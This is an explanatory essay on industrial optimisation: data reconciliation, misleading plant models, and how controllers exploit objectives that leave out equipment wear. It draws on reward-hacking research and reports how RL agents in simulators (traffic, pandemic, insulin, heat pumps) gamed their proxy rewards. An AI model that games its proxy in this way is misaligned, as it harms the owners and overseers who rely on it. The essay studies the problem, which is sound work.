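Process engineers have an older defence against bad readings, called data reconciliation. It adjusts readings by the smallest amounts that make them obey conservation of mass and energy, with the largest adjustments made to readings from the least accurate meters.

Take the earlier column, whose meters showed 10 tonnes an hour going in and 6 and 3.5 coming out, a gap of half a tonne. Suppose the typical error is 0.2 tonnes for the feed meter, 0.1 for the top meter and 0.2 for the bottom one. The square of each typical error is the meter's variance. For a single balance like this one, the rule is:

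size of correction = gap × (variance of this meter ÷ sum of all the variances)

The variances are 0.04, 0.01 and 0.04, which add up to 0.09. The feed reading therefore falls by 0.22 to 9.78 tonnes, the top reading rises by 0.06 to 6.06, and the bottom reading rises by 0.22 to 3.72, so the corrected flows balance.

The size of the gap also helps show whether ordinary meter errors could explain it. With these meters, such errors typically produce a gap of 0.3 tonnes (the square root of 0.09), so a gap of 0.5 tonnes is not unusual. A gap of 1.5 tonnes would be five times the typical size, and spreading it over the three meters would distort two good readings to compensate for one bad one. Engineers should instead look for a broken meter, a leak or a vessel that is filling up.

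An energy balance could help settle the disagreement between the two thermometers. The heat a chiller removes from the building's water is proportional to the water's flow and its drop in temperature. Suppose the water returns from the building at 55°F. The supply sensor shows it leaving the chiller at 45°F, a drop of 10°F, while the chiller's own sensor shows 47°F, a drop of 8°F. If a 10°F drop means 1,000 kW of heat, an 8°F drop means 800 kW. The compressor adds 200 kW, so the loop to the cooling tower should carry away either 1,200 kW or 1,000 kW. If instruments on that loop show 1,190 kW, the supply sensor is probably right.

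The conclusion depends on the other instruments being accurate. A return thermometer that was off by 2°F would produce the same discrepancy, and ruling that out would take another measurement. Spare meters cost money, and a rule-based controller may never have justified the expense. Reconciliation also checks only the quantities in the balance, so the column's corrected flows add up equally well whether the top product is 99% or 88% pure.

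### Models that fit the data and miss the optimum

Even perfect readings would describe only how the plant is running now. To choose better setpoints, an optimiser also needs a model of how the plant would run with different ones. A model can match the readings closely and still lead the optimiser to choose bad setpoints.

Dake, Bindlish and Rawlings (2026), in *A tale of perfect fit and phantom optima*, demonstrated this on a simulated plant that makes vinyl acetate, an industrial chemical. Because the plant was simulated, the researchers knew its most profitable operating point exactly. The profit formula included product revenue and the costs of raw materials and of processing recycled and purged streams. These terms conflict because too much feed passes through the reactor too quickly and lowers the yield, too little feed lowers production, and recycling more gas improves the yield but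 takes more energy. The optimiser could change three feed rates, the fraction of gas recycled and the temperature, and there was a single best combination of these five quantities.

The researchers varied these inputs at random and recorded the concentrations leaving the reactor. The data covered the whole range in which the optimiser would later search, so the models never had to extrapolate. The hybrid models contained the known mass balances and thermodynamics and used neural networks only for the reaction rates. In the black-box models, a neural network learned all of the reactor's behaviour. The researchers set up four hybrid cases and two black-box cases, varying the training measurements, the starting point and the noise. They trained 20 networks for each case from different random starts.

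On held-out test data, the typical error was about 2% or less for the hybrid models and about 5% for the black boxes. Networks within a case also made very similar predictions, which engineers often take as a sign that a model is reliable. The researchers then used each model to search for the most profitable setpoints from three sets of starting guesses, and calculated what the plant would earn at the recommended settings. In the worst cases, the settings recommended by the hybrid models lost about 30% of the achievable profit, and those recommended by the black boxes lost more than 50%. The models' predicted profit had several false peaks, whereas the plant's actual profit had only one peak.

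Some runs did far better than this, and a few lost almost nothing, but the fit did not show which recommendations were bad. The one case that reliably found the true optimum used hybrid models trained directly on the reaction rates, which plants can't normally measure. In another case, training started from those successful networks and continued on noise-free concentration data, which moved the models away from the right answer.

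A conventional model with the correct form of rate equation lost at most 1.28% of profit, even when fitted to about 0.25% of the data with 1% noise in the measurements, so the data were not the problem. In practice, engineers seldom know the correct equation, which is why they use a neural network.

Thin margins help explain how small errors can become large losses. At the simulated plant's optimum, profit was 7.4% of revenue. If a model overestimates output by 2% at some setting and gets the costs right, it overestimates profit there by about 27%. An optimiser searches for the setting with the highest predicted profit, so it tends to choose settings where the model overestimates profit. A loss of 30% of the profit is only about 2% of revenue, but Dake and colleagues nevertheless conclude that a plant facing losses this large might do better without real-time optimisation.

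Plants that use real-time optimisation commonly refit the model to their latest steady measurements before each calculation, a step that Dake and colleagues also call data reconciliation. This corrects a model that has become outdated, for instance because a catalyst has aged. Refitting has to wait for the plant to settle, though newer methods can use measurements taken while conditions are still changing. It also can't fix a model whose equations have the wrong form, because the refitted model may match the plant at today's setpoints and still be wrong about which way to move them. An engineer can measure that direction on the plant by changing a setpoint slightly and seeing how profit changes. Modifier adaptation feeds such measurements back into the optimisation. It can reach the true optimum with an imperfect model, but only if the model's profit surface curves downward in every direction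 there. One of the trained models had placed its optimum where the surface was close to a saddle.

A model is therefore worth testing on how well it predicts the effects of actions, as well as on its fit. Luo and colleagues did this with their half-degree setpoint tests, and they sometimes accepted a larger overall prediction error to get a model that responded correctly to actions. Dake and colleagues want vendors to show that a model can find the known optimum of a benchmark plant before anyone tries it on a real one. Their benchmark is a simplified simulation, so passing it would be a minimum requirement.

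These errors arose because the models had learned badly, not because the reward was misspecified. Every model in the study used the same profit formula, which was the true objective within the simulation. A company can detect such errors from figures it already collects. If a model predicts a profit of €500 an hour and the plant earns €350 after the change, somebody will ask why. The answer may take a while to find, because feed quality and prices change too, and a plant that earns a little more than before may never discover how much profit it missed.

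Now suppose the model is accurate and the plant earns the predicted €500, but the new setpoints cause €100 of extra corrosion every hour. The prediction matches the accounts, but both are €100 too high.

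## What happens to a cost that the objective leaves out?

A controller whose profit formula has no term for corrosion will allow any amount of corrosion in exchange for a small gain in profit. The resulting harm depends on how far the controller can go before something else stops it. Economists and AI researchers have studied this problem mostly for employees and general-purpose AI agents, and some of their assumptions don't hold in an industrial plant.

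### Why an optimiser uses up what it doesn't count

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes the state of the world by L attributes, which in a plant might be output, energy saved, product purity and machine condition. People's utility rises with every attribute, but a shared resource limit, C(s) ≤ 0, stops all of them from being high at once. Here s is the state, and C rises with every attribute. Each attribute also has a floor it can't fall below. The agent's proxy depends on only J of the L attributes, and the agent raises that proxy as far as the limit allows.

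By Theorem 1, if the optimisation settles at one state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its floor there. To prove this, suppose the process settled while machine condition was still above its floor. The agent could let the condition worsen slightly and use the shared resource this frees to increase output. The new state would be feasible and would score higher on the proxy, so the optimisation can't have settled.

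Reaching the floor isn't always bad, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge. Giving up purity that customers barely value may be worth the extra output.

Their own example is a system that recommends content online, scored on advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four scores. No score can fall below zero, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 and the other two at 7, for a total of 16. If the proxy counts only revenue and engagement, and the agent raises both equally, the total first rises, reaching 20 when all four scores are 5. Someone who checked at that point would conclude that the proxy was working. The total then falls to 14.1, lower than at the start, and the agent stops with revenue and engagement at about 7.1 each and the other two at zero.

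The loss in that example is modest, but Theorem 2 gives the conditions under which it has no limit. The theorem requires that, for every utility level u, the set of feasible states with utility of at least u be compact. Roughly, this means that a large enough change in any direction is either impossible or bad. Under this condition, optimizing any fixed proxy that omits an attribute eventually lowers utility to u or below, however low u is, provided that the omitted attribute's minimum value is low enough. Without compactness, at least one incomplete proxy can avoid this.

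Compactness follows under fairly ordinary conditions: utility and resource use are both sums over the attributes, raising an attribute always uses at least some minimum amount of resource per unit, and each further unit of resource put into an attribute adds less utility than the one before, with the gain approaching zero.

### Does a plant meet these conditions?

Diminishing returns are common in industrial plants, where the last fraction of a percent of yield usually takes the most steam. The other conditions fit these plants less well.

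A machine's condition can get no worse than wrecked. If replacing a compressor and losing production in the meantime would cost $2 million, then neglecting the compressor can cost at most that much, though this could still cancel many years of energy savings. An explosion or a death would be far worse, so the theorem gives more reason to worry about safety than about wear.

The proof of Theorem 1 also assumes that reducing an omitted attribute always frees resources that can be used to raise the proxy. This is often untrue in industrial plants. For example, a worn bearing can make a motor draw more power, so neglecting it would eventually hurt the metered objective too. The theorem also assumes that the agent can keep optimizing until it reaches the best feasible score, whereas an industrial controller can usually adjust only a few setpoints within fixed ranges.

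Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that optimisation can be safe if people review the state of the world at regular intervals and revise the proxy to target the attributes that currently matter most. This works only if the agent doesn't change the world too quickly relative to the time between reviews and doesn't waste resources. An engineer can review an energy bill every month, but if someone opens the compressor for inspection only once a year, a controller that adjusts it every five minutes makes about 105,000 decisions between inspections.

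### A machine's speed and its wear

An invented example gives a sense of the sizes involved. A machine runs at speed x, where 1 is its rated speed. Its metered margin, the value of the output minus the cost of feed and energy, is 120x − 40x² dollars an hour. The machine also wears, at a cost of 10x⁴ dollars an hour that no meter records. The true value of running it is therefore:

true value = 120x − 40x² − 10x⁴

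Suppose the existing controller runs the machine at 0.9. A new controller that maximises the metered margin will choose 1.5, where the slope of the margin, 120 − 80x, reaches zero. The margin rises from $75.60 to $90 an hour, a gain of 19%. But the cost of wear rises from about $6.60 to $50.60 an hour, so the true value falls from $69.00 to $39.40. If an inspection reveals the wear after six months of continuous running, the change has already cost about $130,000.

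The best speed is 1, where the machine is worth $70 an hour. The table compares several ways of choosing the speed.

| How the speed is chosen | Speed | Metered margin ($/h) | Wear ($/h) | True value ($/h) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wear priced at twice its cost | 0.86 | 73.7 | 5.5 | 68.2 |
| Incumbent controller | 0.90 | 75.6 | 6.6 | 69.0 |
| Wear priced correctly | 1.00 | 80.0 | 10.0 | 70.0 |
| Margin maximised, speed capped at 1.1 | 1.10 | 83.6 | 14.6 | 69.0 |
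| Wear priced at half its cost | 1.13 | 84.7 | 16.6 | 68.1 |
| Wear priced at a quarter of its cost | 1.25 | 87.6 | 24.7 | 62.9 |
| Margin maximised, wear ignored | 1.50 | 90.0 | 50.6 | 39.4 |

Ignoring wear costs $30.60 an hour compared with running at the best speed. Using an estimate of wear that is half or twice the true figure recovers about 94% of that loss, because true value is nearly flat around its peak. Close to the best speed, the hourly loss in dollars is about 100 times the square of the error in speed, so an error of 0.1 costs about $1 an hour. An error of 0.5 costs about $30 an hour.

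A rough estimate of the cost of wear can recover most of the loss when wear can't be measured precisely, but the plant may still be worse off than before. With wear priced at half its cost, the accounts show a gain of $9 an hour over the incumbent controller, while the true value falls by about $1. This is a mild case of reward hacking under the definition of Laidlaw and colleagues, which compares a new controller with an existing one. The new controller beats this incumbent only if the estimate is between about 62% and 164% of the true cost. The cap at 1.1 only matches the incumbent. A rough estimate is therefore most useful where the incumbent is running badly. An incumbent that experienced operators have tuned for years may already take wear into account, even if nobody has written it down.

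The example also departs from Theorem 1, because the controller stops raising the speed long before it wrecks the machine. Above a speed of 1.5, metered costs grow faster than revenue. If the −40x² term is the energy bill, high energy prices protect the machine, and cheaper energy weakens that protection. With no change to the formula or the controller, a 25% fall in the energy price would move the peak margin to a speed of 2, where wear costs $160 an hour and the machine actually loses $40 an hour.

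### When a rough estimate isn't enough

Some damage begins abruptly, and rough estimates that look good on a smooth cost curve can then fail. Suppose a seal begins to fail above a speed of 1.12, which costs a further $200 an hour. The controller that counts wear at half its cost runs at 1.13, so the machine loses about $132 an hour. The cap at 1.1 avoids this failure, but it wouldn't if the seal began to fail above 1.05. Engineers need to know where such a threshold is, and they can't find it from a price based on average wear.

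Rough estimates also work less well when many costs are missing. Suppose four more unmetered costs rise with speed, each as large as the cost of wear, and the engineers price only the wear, with perfect accuracy. The controller again chooses a speed of 1, where the machine is now worth $30 an hour. That is less than the $42.80 it would be worth at the incumbent's speed of 0.9. The best speed is now 0.69, where it would be worth $52.40.

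When a controller adjusts several setpoints, limiting one of them may move the cost that the objective leaves out somewhere else. For example, a limit on speed may lead the controller to raise the pressure instead.

Including every cost doesn't remove the problem if the weights are wrong. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) extend Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model to proxies that rise with every attribute people care about but trade them off differently. They did this partly because, by their account, Neth (2026) had objected that the original model considers only proxies that omit attributes. The Pareto frontier is the set of states in which no attribute can improve without another getting worse. They show that when the set of feasible states is bounded, some proxy of this kind leads to an outcome worth η or less if and only if some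 state on the frontier is worth η or less.

The machine's frontier runs from a speed of 0 to a speed of 1.5. Its worst point is a speed of 0, where the machine is idle and produces no value. A controller would approach that point if someone set the price of wear far too high, but the price would have to be about 40 times too high before the controller did worse than one that ignored wear. Cross and colleagues prove that bad proxies exist but say they haven't shown them to be likely, and in this example it takes a large pricing error to produce one.

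A small error in the objective is usually more dangerous when it rewards a means to an end than when it gives too little weight to a real cost. In the main example of *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), an agent passes through an intermediate state on its way to a valuable goal. If the proxy rewards the intermediate state even slightly, the agent scores best by staying there. The plant equivalent might be a small hourly bonus for keeping a buffer tank full, added because a full tank helps the plant meet orders. A controller could collect the bonus indefinitely by not shipping the product.

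### Paying people for the part of the job that shows

Employers had this problem long before learning controllers existed. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, consider production workers who must make parts and look after their machines. If the employer pays them by the part, they may overwork or neglect the machines. In the economists' model, workers divide their attention among tasks, and a stronger reward for one task draws attention away from the others. The harder it is to measure the other tasks, the weaker the reward for the measured one should be. In some cases the best contract is a fixed wage, even when the employer can measure output well.

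That solution works because people on a fixed wage still do some work, whereas a controller with a fixed reward has no basis for choosing one action over another. Weakening the reward doesn't help either. Halving a worker's bonus shifts some attention back to the machine, but halving the controller's margin formula gives 60x − 20x², which still peaks at a speed of 1.5. Putting a price on wear does change the controller's choice, because it changes the size of one term relative to the other.

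Other parts of the analysis carry over better. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that the bonus for output should be small when the employer owns the machine and can't measure its value. The bonus can be larger when the worker owns the machine, because the worker bears the loss from wear, although the worker may then be too careful with it. Adding a term for the machine's remaining value to a controller's objective has a similar effect to making the worker an owner, but it requires measuring that value, which the employer couldn't do. They also treat restrictions as a substitute for rewards, one that employers use most where performance is hard to assess.

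They also suggest separating the jobs, giving the tasks that are easy to measure to one worker and the rest to another. Plants with a maintenance crew already do this, and the crew can oil the bearings whatever the controller does. But the choice of speed determines both output and wear, so a plant can't assign output to the controller and wear to the crew.

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the same economics to AI agents. In their model, an agent's behaviour depends partly on its evaluation and partly on what its owner wants. If λ is the share that depends on the evaluation, the agent gives an unmeasured quality only (1 − λ) times the weight its owner gives it. They prove that for any λ between 0 and 1, the agent puts too little effort into unmeasured qualities and the owner is worse off as a result. A plant controller is the extreme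 case because its behaviour depends only on its reward, so λ is 1 and it gives unmeasured qualities no weight.

They also argue that agents with more tools are harder to evaluate, because any two tools can interact and someone has to check each pair. If setpoints interact as tools do, engineers would have 66 pairs to check for Luo and colleagues' cooling controller, which chose 12 values, and only one for a column with two free setpoints. Many of those pairs may not matter, and engineers know more about them from the plant's physics than anyone knows about most software tools. Still, engineers are more likely to overlook a cost that appears only when two settings change together.

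Wang and Huang prove that the distortion is inevitable under their assumptions, but not that it is large. If wear in the speed example cost a hundredth as much, ignoring it would still be a mistake, but would cost only about one cent an hour.

### How rarely one reward can safely replace another

A stronger guarantee would be a proxy that is unhackable as Skalse and colleagues define it, meaning that gains on the proxy never lower the true reward. They prove that if a controller can choose its actions with any probabilities, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all behaviour exactly as the true reward does or if one of the two rewards is constant. A constant proxy, like the fixed wage, is safe but gives the controller nothing to optimise.

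Restricting the controller's choices makes unhackable proxies possible. If the machine can run only at a constant speed of 0.5, 0.75 or 1, its margins are $50, $67.50 and $80, and its true values are $49.40, $64.30 and $70. Both measures rank the speeds in the same order, so the controller can't raise the margin by choosing a speed with a lower true value. Skalse and colleagues prove that every finite set of behaviours has some useful pair of rewards with this property, though the formula an engineer chooses may not belong to such a pair.

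Random choices bring the problem back even below the rated speed. Compare running steadily at 0.7 with tossing a coin each hour between 0.5 and 1:

| Behaviour | Average metered margin ($/h) | Average true value ($/h) |
|---|---|---|
| Steady speed of 0.7 | 64.4 | 62.0 |
| Coin toss between 0.5 and 1 | 65.0 | 59.7 |

The margin is higher for the coin toss and the true value is higher for the steady speed, so the margin is hackable. Yet a controller that maximises the margin at speeds up to 1 will run at 1, which is the best speed by either measure. A proxy can therefore fail Skalse and colleagues' test and still lead to the right decision. They acknowledge that their definition is conservative, and it is probably too strict for industry. A plant needs its controller to choose a good setting, even if the formula would rank some poor settings wrongly.

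### When leaving a cost out does no harm

A cost is safe to omit if the controller can't affect it. The site's rent is the same at every speed, so including it would lower every score equally and change no decision. Skogestad leaves capital costs out of his hourly profit formula on similar grounds. These costs are fixed over an hour, but over a decade they depend on how much the controller wears the equipment, since a machine that lasts six years instead of ten has to be replaced sooner.

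Leaving out a cost is also harmless when that cost falls along with the metered one. Economists distinguish tasks that are substitutes from tasks that are complements. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) describes effort on one task as making effort on a substitute harder and effort on a complement easier. If slowing a pump saves electricity and reduces wear on its bearings, an objective that counts only electricity also protects the bearings. But the same objective might favour switching the pump on and off more often, and the two goals could then conflict.

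Whether maximising the margin raises or lowers the true value can depend on where the plant starts. Suppose the incumbent had been running the machine at 1.7 instead of 0.9. Its margin would be $88.40 and its true value only $4.90. Maximising the margin would reduce the speed to 1.5 and raise the true value to $39.40, whereas it lowered the true value when the plant started at 0.9. The new speed would still leave more than $30 an hour of avoidable loss.

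A limit can also make an omission harmless by accident. If the motor can't exceed the rated speed, the controller that ignores wear runs at 1, the best speed. If someone later fits a larger motor, the controller will run faster than that, and the omission will start to cost money.

Engineers often know the direction of an effect before they know its size. For each setpoint, they can ask whether the change that improves the metered objective raises or lowers the omitted cost. If it lowers the cost throughout the permitted range, they can leave the cost out. If it raises the cost, even a rough penalty is worth adding to the objective, unless the current setting is already close to the best one. The answer depends on how well they know the plant, and it can change if the permitted range changes.

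### Experiments with faulty rewards

Five faulty rewards did harm in the 2022 simulations by Pan and colleagues, four of them suddenly as the models grew. Their pandemic simulator is the clearest case of an omitted cost. The true reward counted public health, the economy and the political cost of restrictions, but the proxy left out the political cost. Larger models learned to tighten restrictions early, before many people were ill, when the public could see no reason for them. This kept both hospital use and the average level of restrictions low, so the models did well on everything the proxy measured.

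In the insulin simulator, the proxy covered the patient's risk of dangerous blood sugar levels but left out the price of treatment, which anyone could look up. Larger models reduced the risk but used more insulin. At $0.32 a unit for insulin and $1,350 for an emergency visit, the treatment cost more than the avoided visits saved. That was a worse result for a patient who has to choose the cheapest treatment. Blood sugar and the price of treatment could both be measured, but the outcome depended on whose objective the designer had in mind.

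One of the harmless cases came from a video game in which the player flies a plane along a river. The proxy rewarded the agent for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game's score. Better agents shot less, but they survived longer and earned points by passing checkpoints, so the omitted quantity improved along with the proxy. (Some agents did find a bug that kept the plane parked at the start.)

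To make their agents more capable, Pan and colleagues enlarged the neural networks by factors of 100 to 10,000, trained for longer, allowed finer control and supplied better observations. In the traffic simulator, finer control lowered the true reward but left the proxy reward about the same. In the pandemic simulator, more testing for infection had a similar but smaller effect. Hardware upgrades in a plant, such as a faster valve or a more accurate energy meter, also let a controller pursue a flawed objective more effectively.

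In most of the settings, the proxy and the true reward were positively correlated, but agents still exploited the difference between them, so the problem was hard to predict from past data. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad behaviour by comparing each agent's actions with those of a trusted agent. Every detector they tried scored below 60% on at least one task, where guessing would score 50%.

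Laidlaw and colleagues later used three of the same simulators and published the size of the losses. The scores below are true rewards, so higher is better, and the traffic score is the negative of total commute time:

| Simulator | Existing policy | Trained on the proxy | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −2.65 |
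| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −43.4 |

By this measure, the traffic agent trained on average speed did about 25 times as badly as the existing policy, which imitated human drivers. The insulin figures come from a reversed version of the problem, in which the proxy rewards saving money on insulin and the true reward is the patient's health. An agent trained on either cost or health sacrificed the other. Penalising agents for straying from the existing policy prevented most of the damage in these tests.

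These losses are much larger than the one in the speed example, partly because the agents could behave in more ways. A car that stops on a ramp can delay the people in it almost indefinitely. The researchers also picked rewards that they expected to be instructive, so the share that failed can't be used to estimate how often rewards fail in industry.

Recent theory supports the view that a controller's capability matters as much as its objective. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) notes that most known cases of reward hacking are benign and that designers can typically fix them by changing the objective. It then studies agents that pursue a fixed objective based only on outcomes. Under the paper's conditions, a sufficiently capable agent in a complex environment behaves catastrophically, because specifying a safe objective would take an impractical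 amount of information. Random behaviour is safe under the same conditions, and limiting the agent's capability by the right amount gives good results. One example in the paper is a superintelligent coding agent that maintains an energy grid's software.

A controller that sets two temperatures is far from that. Its small range of actions prevents much of the harm that a perfect objective would otherwise have to prevent. But this safety depends on the whole arrangement, so a company loses some of it by giving the controller more equipment to run or letting it rewrite its own schedules.

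Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, try to allow for costs that nobody has identified. Their method assumes only that the true reward has a certain correlation with the proxy under the existing policy, and trains the agent to do as well as possible under the worst reward that fits this assumption. In five simulated settings, agents trained this way did better in the worst case than those trained with Laidlaw and colleagues' method. In one version, the designer lists features that might matter, such as speed and acceleration, and the method reports which weights on them would do the most harm. An engineer could use those weights to decide what to measure next.

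The correlation places no restriction on the true reward in states the existing policy never reaches, so the worst case there can be arbitrarily bad, and better training can't fix this. If the machine has only run between 0.8 and 1 times its rated speed, its records may be consistent both with wear that grows gently above that range and with wear that destroys the machine at 1.2 times the rated speed. Someone has to find out which is true from the physics, the manufacturer or a test before the controller is allowed to run above the rated speed.

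## Can equipment wear be written into the objective?

To penalize wear directly, engineers have to know how much wear each action causes. No meter on a running plant shows the damage done in the past five minutes, so engineers who want a learning controller to limit wear base its reward on quantities they can count or calculate. They have used the number of times a machine starts, the length of each run, and the stress in a steel pipe.

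### Why wear is hard to observe

Fatigue and creep limit the life of much hot machinery. Fatigue is the growth of cracks under repeated changes in stress, and creep is the slow stretching of hot metal under load. Kallappa, Holmes and Ray (1997) explain in *Life-extending Control of Fossil Fuel Power Plants* why such damage rarely shows in ordinary readings. Small cracks in a turbine blade do not change its vibration frequency, so vibration readings cannot show how roughly operators have treated the turbine until the blade's life is almost over.

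Counting running hours isn't enough to measure wear, because much of the damage happens when conditions change. A power plant's parts are usually under low stress in steady running and high stress when the plant starts, stops or changes its output. According to Kallappa and colleagues, the usual recommendation for a plant with a 40-year life is at most 100 cold starts. A plant with one cold start a month would reach that limit in just over eight years.

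Average readings can also understate wear. Running a component 14°C above its intended temperature halves its life, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *technology for a longer life*. Suppose the rule also works in reverse, so that running 14°C cooler doubles the life. A component that spends half its time 14°C too hot and half 14°C too cool has the right average temperature, but it wears at twice the normal rate while hot and half the normal rate while cool. Overall, it wears out 25% faster than a component held at the intended temperature, even before counting fatigue from heating and cooling.

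Power companies have seen this kind of damage in plants run without learning controllers. Engineers designed most coal plants to run at a steady output, but as wind and solar power grew, many plants began to vary their output and to shut down and restart more often. The Electric Power Research Institute's *Primer on Flexible Operations in Fossil Plants* (2013) warns that this can damage equipment, shorten its life and cause more outages. A project presentation at the US National Energy Technology Laboratory describes how the damage occurs in boiler headers, the thick-walled pipes that collect steam. Starting and stopping puts the thick metal through large swings in stress, which makes cracks form and grow.

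Texas's grid operator pays power plants for being able to change their output quickly, whether or not it calls on them to do so, according to Power Magazine. The Sim Gideon plant, which opened in 1970, acquired a system that could maximise the speed of those changes, which a meter can record. Rapid changes in metal temperature also stress the turbine's rotor and shorten its life, so the engineers had to raise the speed while limiting the stress. An objective built only from the grid payments would have left out the need to limit stress.

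EPRI's list of effects also includes a higher heat rate, meaning that the plant burns more fuel for each unit of electricity. A fuel meter therefore eventually registers some of the damage, but only after it has happened, and an engineer cannot tell from the reading which of several thousand load changes caused it.

### A price for every start

The most direct way to include wear is to charge the controller each time a machine starts. Ahmed, Dixit and Brusey (2026), in *Learning to Modulate, Not to Cycle*, did this for a heat pump in a simulated house. They took the cost of replacing the compressor as about €2,000 and its rated life as about 150,000 starts, which gives:

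wear cost per start = €2,000 ÷ 150,000 = €0.0133

Every 15 minutes, the controller received this reward:

reward = −(discomfort + electricity cost + wear cost)

Discomfort is the number of degrees by which the room is too warm or too cold, multiplied by the time in hours. The costs of electricity and starts are in euros, and all three terms have a weight of 1, so an hour at one degree too cold counts as much as €1 of electricity or 75 starts. The researchers also added a surcharge for starts less than an hour apart.

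Charging for wear each time the compressor starts avoids the delay between the wear and the eventual repair cost. RL usually gives later rewards less weight, and in this study the weight fell by 1% with each 15-minute step. A €2,000 compressor failure a month away would therefore have counted for less than a billionth of a euro, so charging only for the repair would have had practically no effect on the controller's decisions.

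Ahmed and colleagues point out that a controller can bring the wear cost to zero by never running the compressor or by never stopping it. The discomfort term rules out the first option, because the house would freeze. They regard the second as harmless, since heat pumps with variable-speed compressors are meant to run for long periods at partial power.

They trained two standard RL algorithms, soft actor-critic (SAC) and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), on the same reward. They then tested both on a more detailed simulator for 14 days of peak heating demand and 14 typical days:

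| Controller | Starts per day (peak / typical) | Discomfort in degree-hours (peak / typical) | Change in electricity cost (peak / typical) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing | 1.07 / 1.50 | 8.4 / 9.4 | – |
| SAC | 0 / 0 | 0.8 / 6.3 | +11% / +53% |
| PPO | 4.29 / 2.64 | 6.9 / 9.1 | −31% / −38% |

SAC never stopped the compressor, and PPO started it two to four times as often as the existing controller. Ahmed and colleagues attribute the difference to the algorithms. SAC's bonus for varied actions favours settings between fully on and fully off, while PPO tended to switch between the extremes. So the penalty per start did not alone determine how often the compressor started.

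The zero depends partly on when the compressor counts as running. The formula counts it as running whenever the command exceeds 0.1% of full power, but Ahmed and colleagues say a real variable-speed compressor can run stably only above about 10% to 20%. SAC's average command on the typical days was 9.8%, so for at least part of that time it commanded less power than a real compressor could steadily deliver. A real compressor might have stopped and restarted without the formula counting any starts. They acknowledge that their threshold is permissive and suggest testing a stricter one.

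The price per start also looks odd given the results. At 1.07 starts a day, the existing controller would take 384 years to reach 150,000 starts, and even PPO at its worst would take 96. If the rating is right, something else will wear out the compressor first. Running hours are an obvious candidate, but the formula doesn't price them, so a controller that never stops the compressor could shorten its life at zero wear cost. If the rating is far too high for a compressor in a real house, each start should cost much more than €0.0133.

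Ahmed and colleagues calculate that over the peak fortnight, SAC saved €0.20 of wear by avoiding 15 starts and spent only €0.10 more on electricity. But their table gives the heat pump's energy use as about 3.5 kWh for the whole fortnight, less than a house normally needs for one winter day, so the energy and cost figures are probably per square metre of floor. For a house of 100 square metres, the extra electricity would then cost about €10, or 50 times the wear it avoided. It also made the house much warmer, which may well be worth €10, but protecting the compressor would not justify the expense.

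### Penalties at a research factory

*The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of RL on real equipment at the ETA Research Factory at the Technical University of Darmstadt. The factory's high-temperature heating network has a gas boiler, a heat store and two combined heat and power units, which burn gas to make both heat and electricity. The RL controller worked at the supervisory level, choosing every three minutes which machines to run and at which of two temperature setpoints. If a tank temperature left its permitted range, the existing rule-based controller took over until the temperature recovered.

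The engineers knew that frequent starts wear out the heat and power units, whose manufacturer asks for an average run of at least three hours. They protected the units in two ways. They blocked any command that would have stopped a unit within three hours of its start, and they put switching into the reward:

reward = −(electricity, gas and maintenance costs + weighted penalties)

The penalties covered temperature errors, switching on, running for less than the minimum time, and ending a training run early by breaking a temperature limit. Unlike Ahmed and colleagues, the engineers did not try to work out what a start costs. Lademann and colleagues say that operators can't directly express wear in money, so the weights have to reflect their priorities. The engineers chose those weights using the incumbent's behaviour as a reference.

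The results cover 90 simulated days and a three-day test of each controller on the real network:

| Measure | Simulation: incumbent | Simulation: RL | Real: incumbent | Real: RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cost (cents per kWh) | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Wear metric (hours, higher is better) | 15.6 | 4.4 | 11.2 | 10.8 |
| Temperature shortfall (°C) | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Energy efficiency (%) | 69.7 | 72.1 | 74.7 | 72.4 |
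| Total reward | −1,839 | −1,345 | −95 | −297 |

Lademann and colleagues give no formula for the wear metric. They report it in hours and explain it by referring to the manufacturer's minimum average run, so it appears to be the average time a heat and power unit runs between starting and stopping.

In simulation, the RL controller cut operating costs by 18%, but the average run fell from 15.6 hours under the incumbent to 4.4. The controller obeyed the three-hour minimum but used up most of the margin the incumbent had kept above it. Only the switching penalty gave that margin any value in the objective, and the total reward still rose, so by the engineers' own weights the cheaper energy was worth the extra starts.

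Whether they were right depends on the true cost of a start. Suppose the network supplies 100 kWh an hour, so that saving 1.6 cents per kWh saves €1.60 an hour. If one unit runs throughout apart from brief stops, shortening its average run from 15.6 hours to 4.4 adds about one start every six hours. The change then saves money if each extra start causes less than about €10 of wear beyond what the maintenance term already includes. A service engineer who knows the price of an overhaul could probably say whether that extra wear is above or below €10, even without knowing the exact figure.

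The average run length can't show how many extra starts there were, because it is total running time divided by the number of starts. If the units ran for 156 hours in total, an average run of 15.6 hours means 10 starts and an average of 4.4 means about 35. But the RL controller left the second heat and power unit off the whole time. If that cut total running time by half, the same 4.4-hour average would mean only about 18 starts. A count of starts for each machine would measure the difference directly, and any control system can log one.

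Judging by its description, the metric also leaves out the heat store. In both simulation and reality, the RL controller kept the store permanently active and often switched it between charging and discharging. Every change operates some combination of valves and pumps. Trading engine wear for valve and pump wear may be worthwhile, since a valve is much cheaper to replace than an engine, but the metric would look just as good if it weren't.

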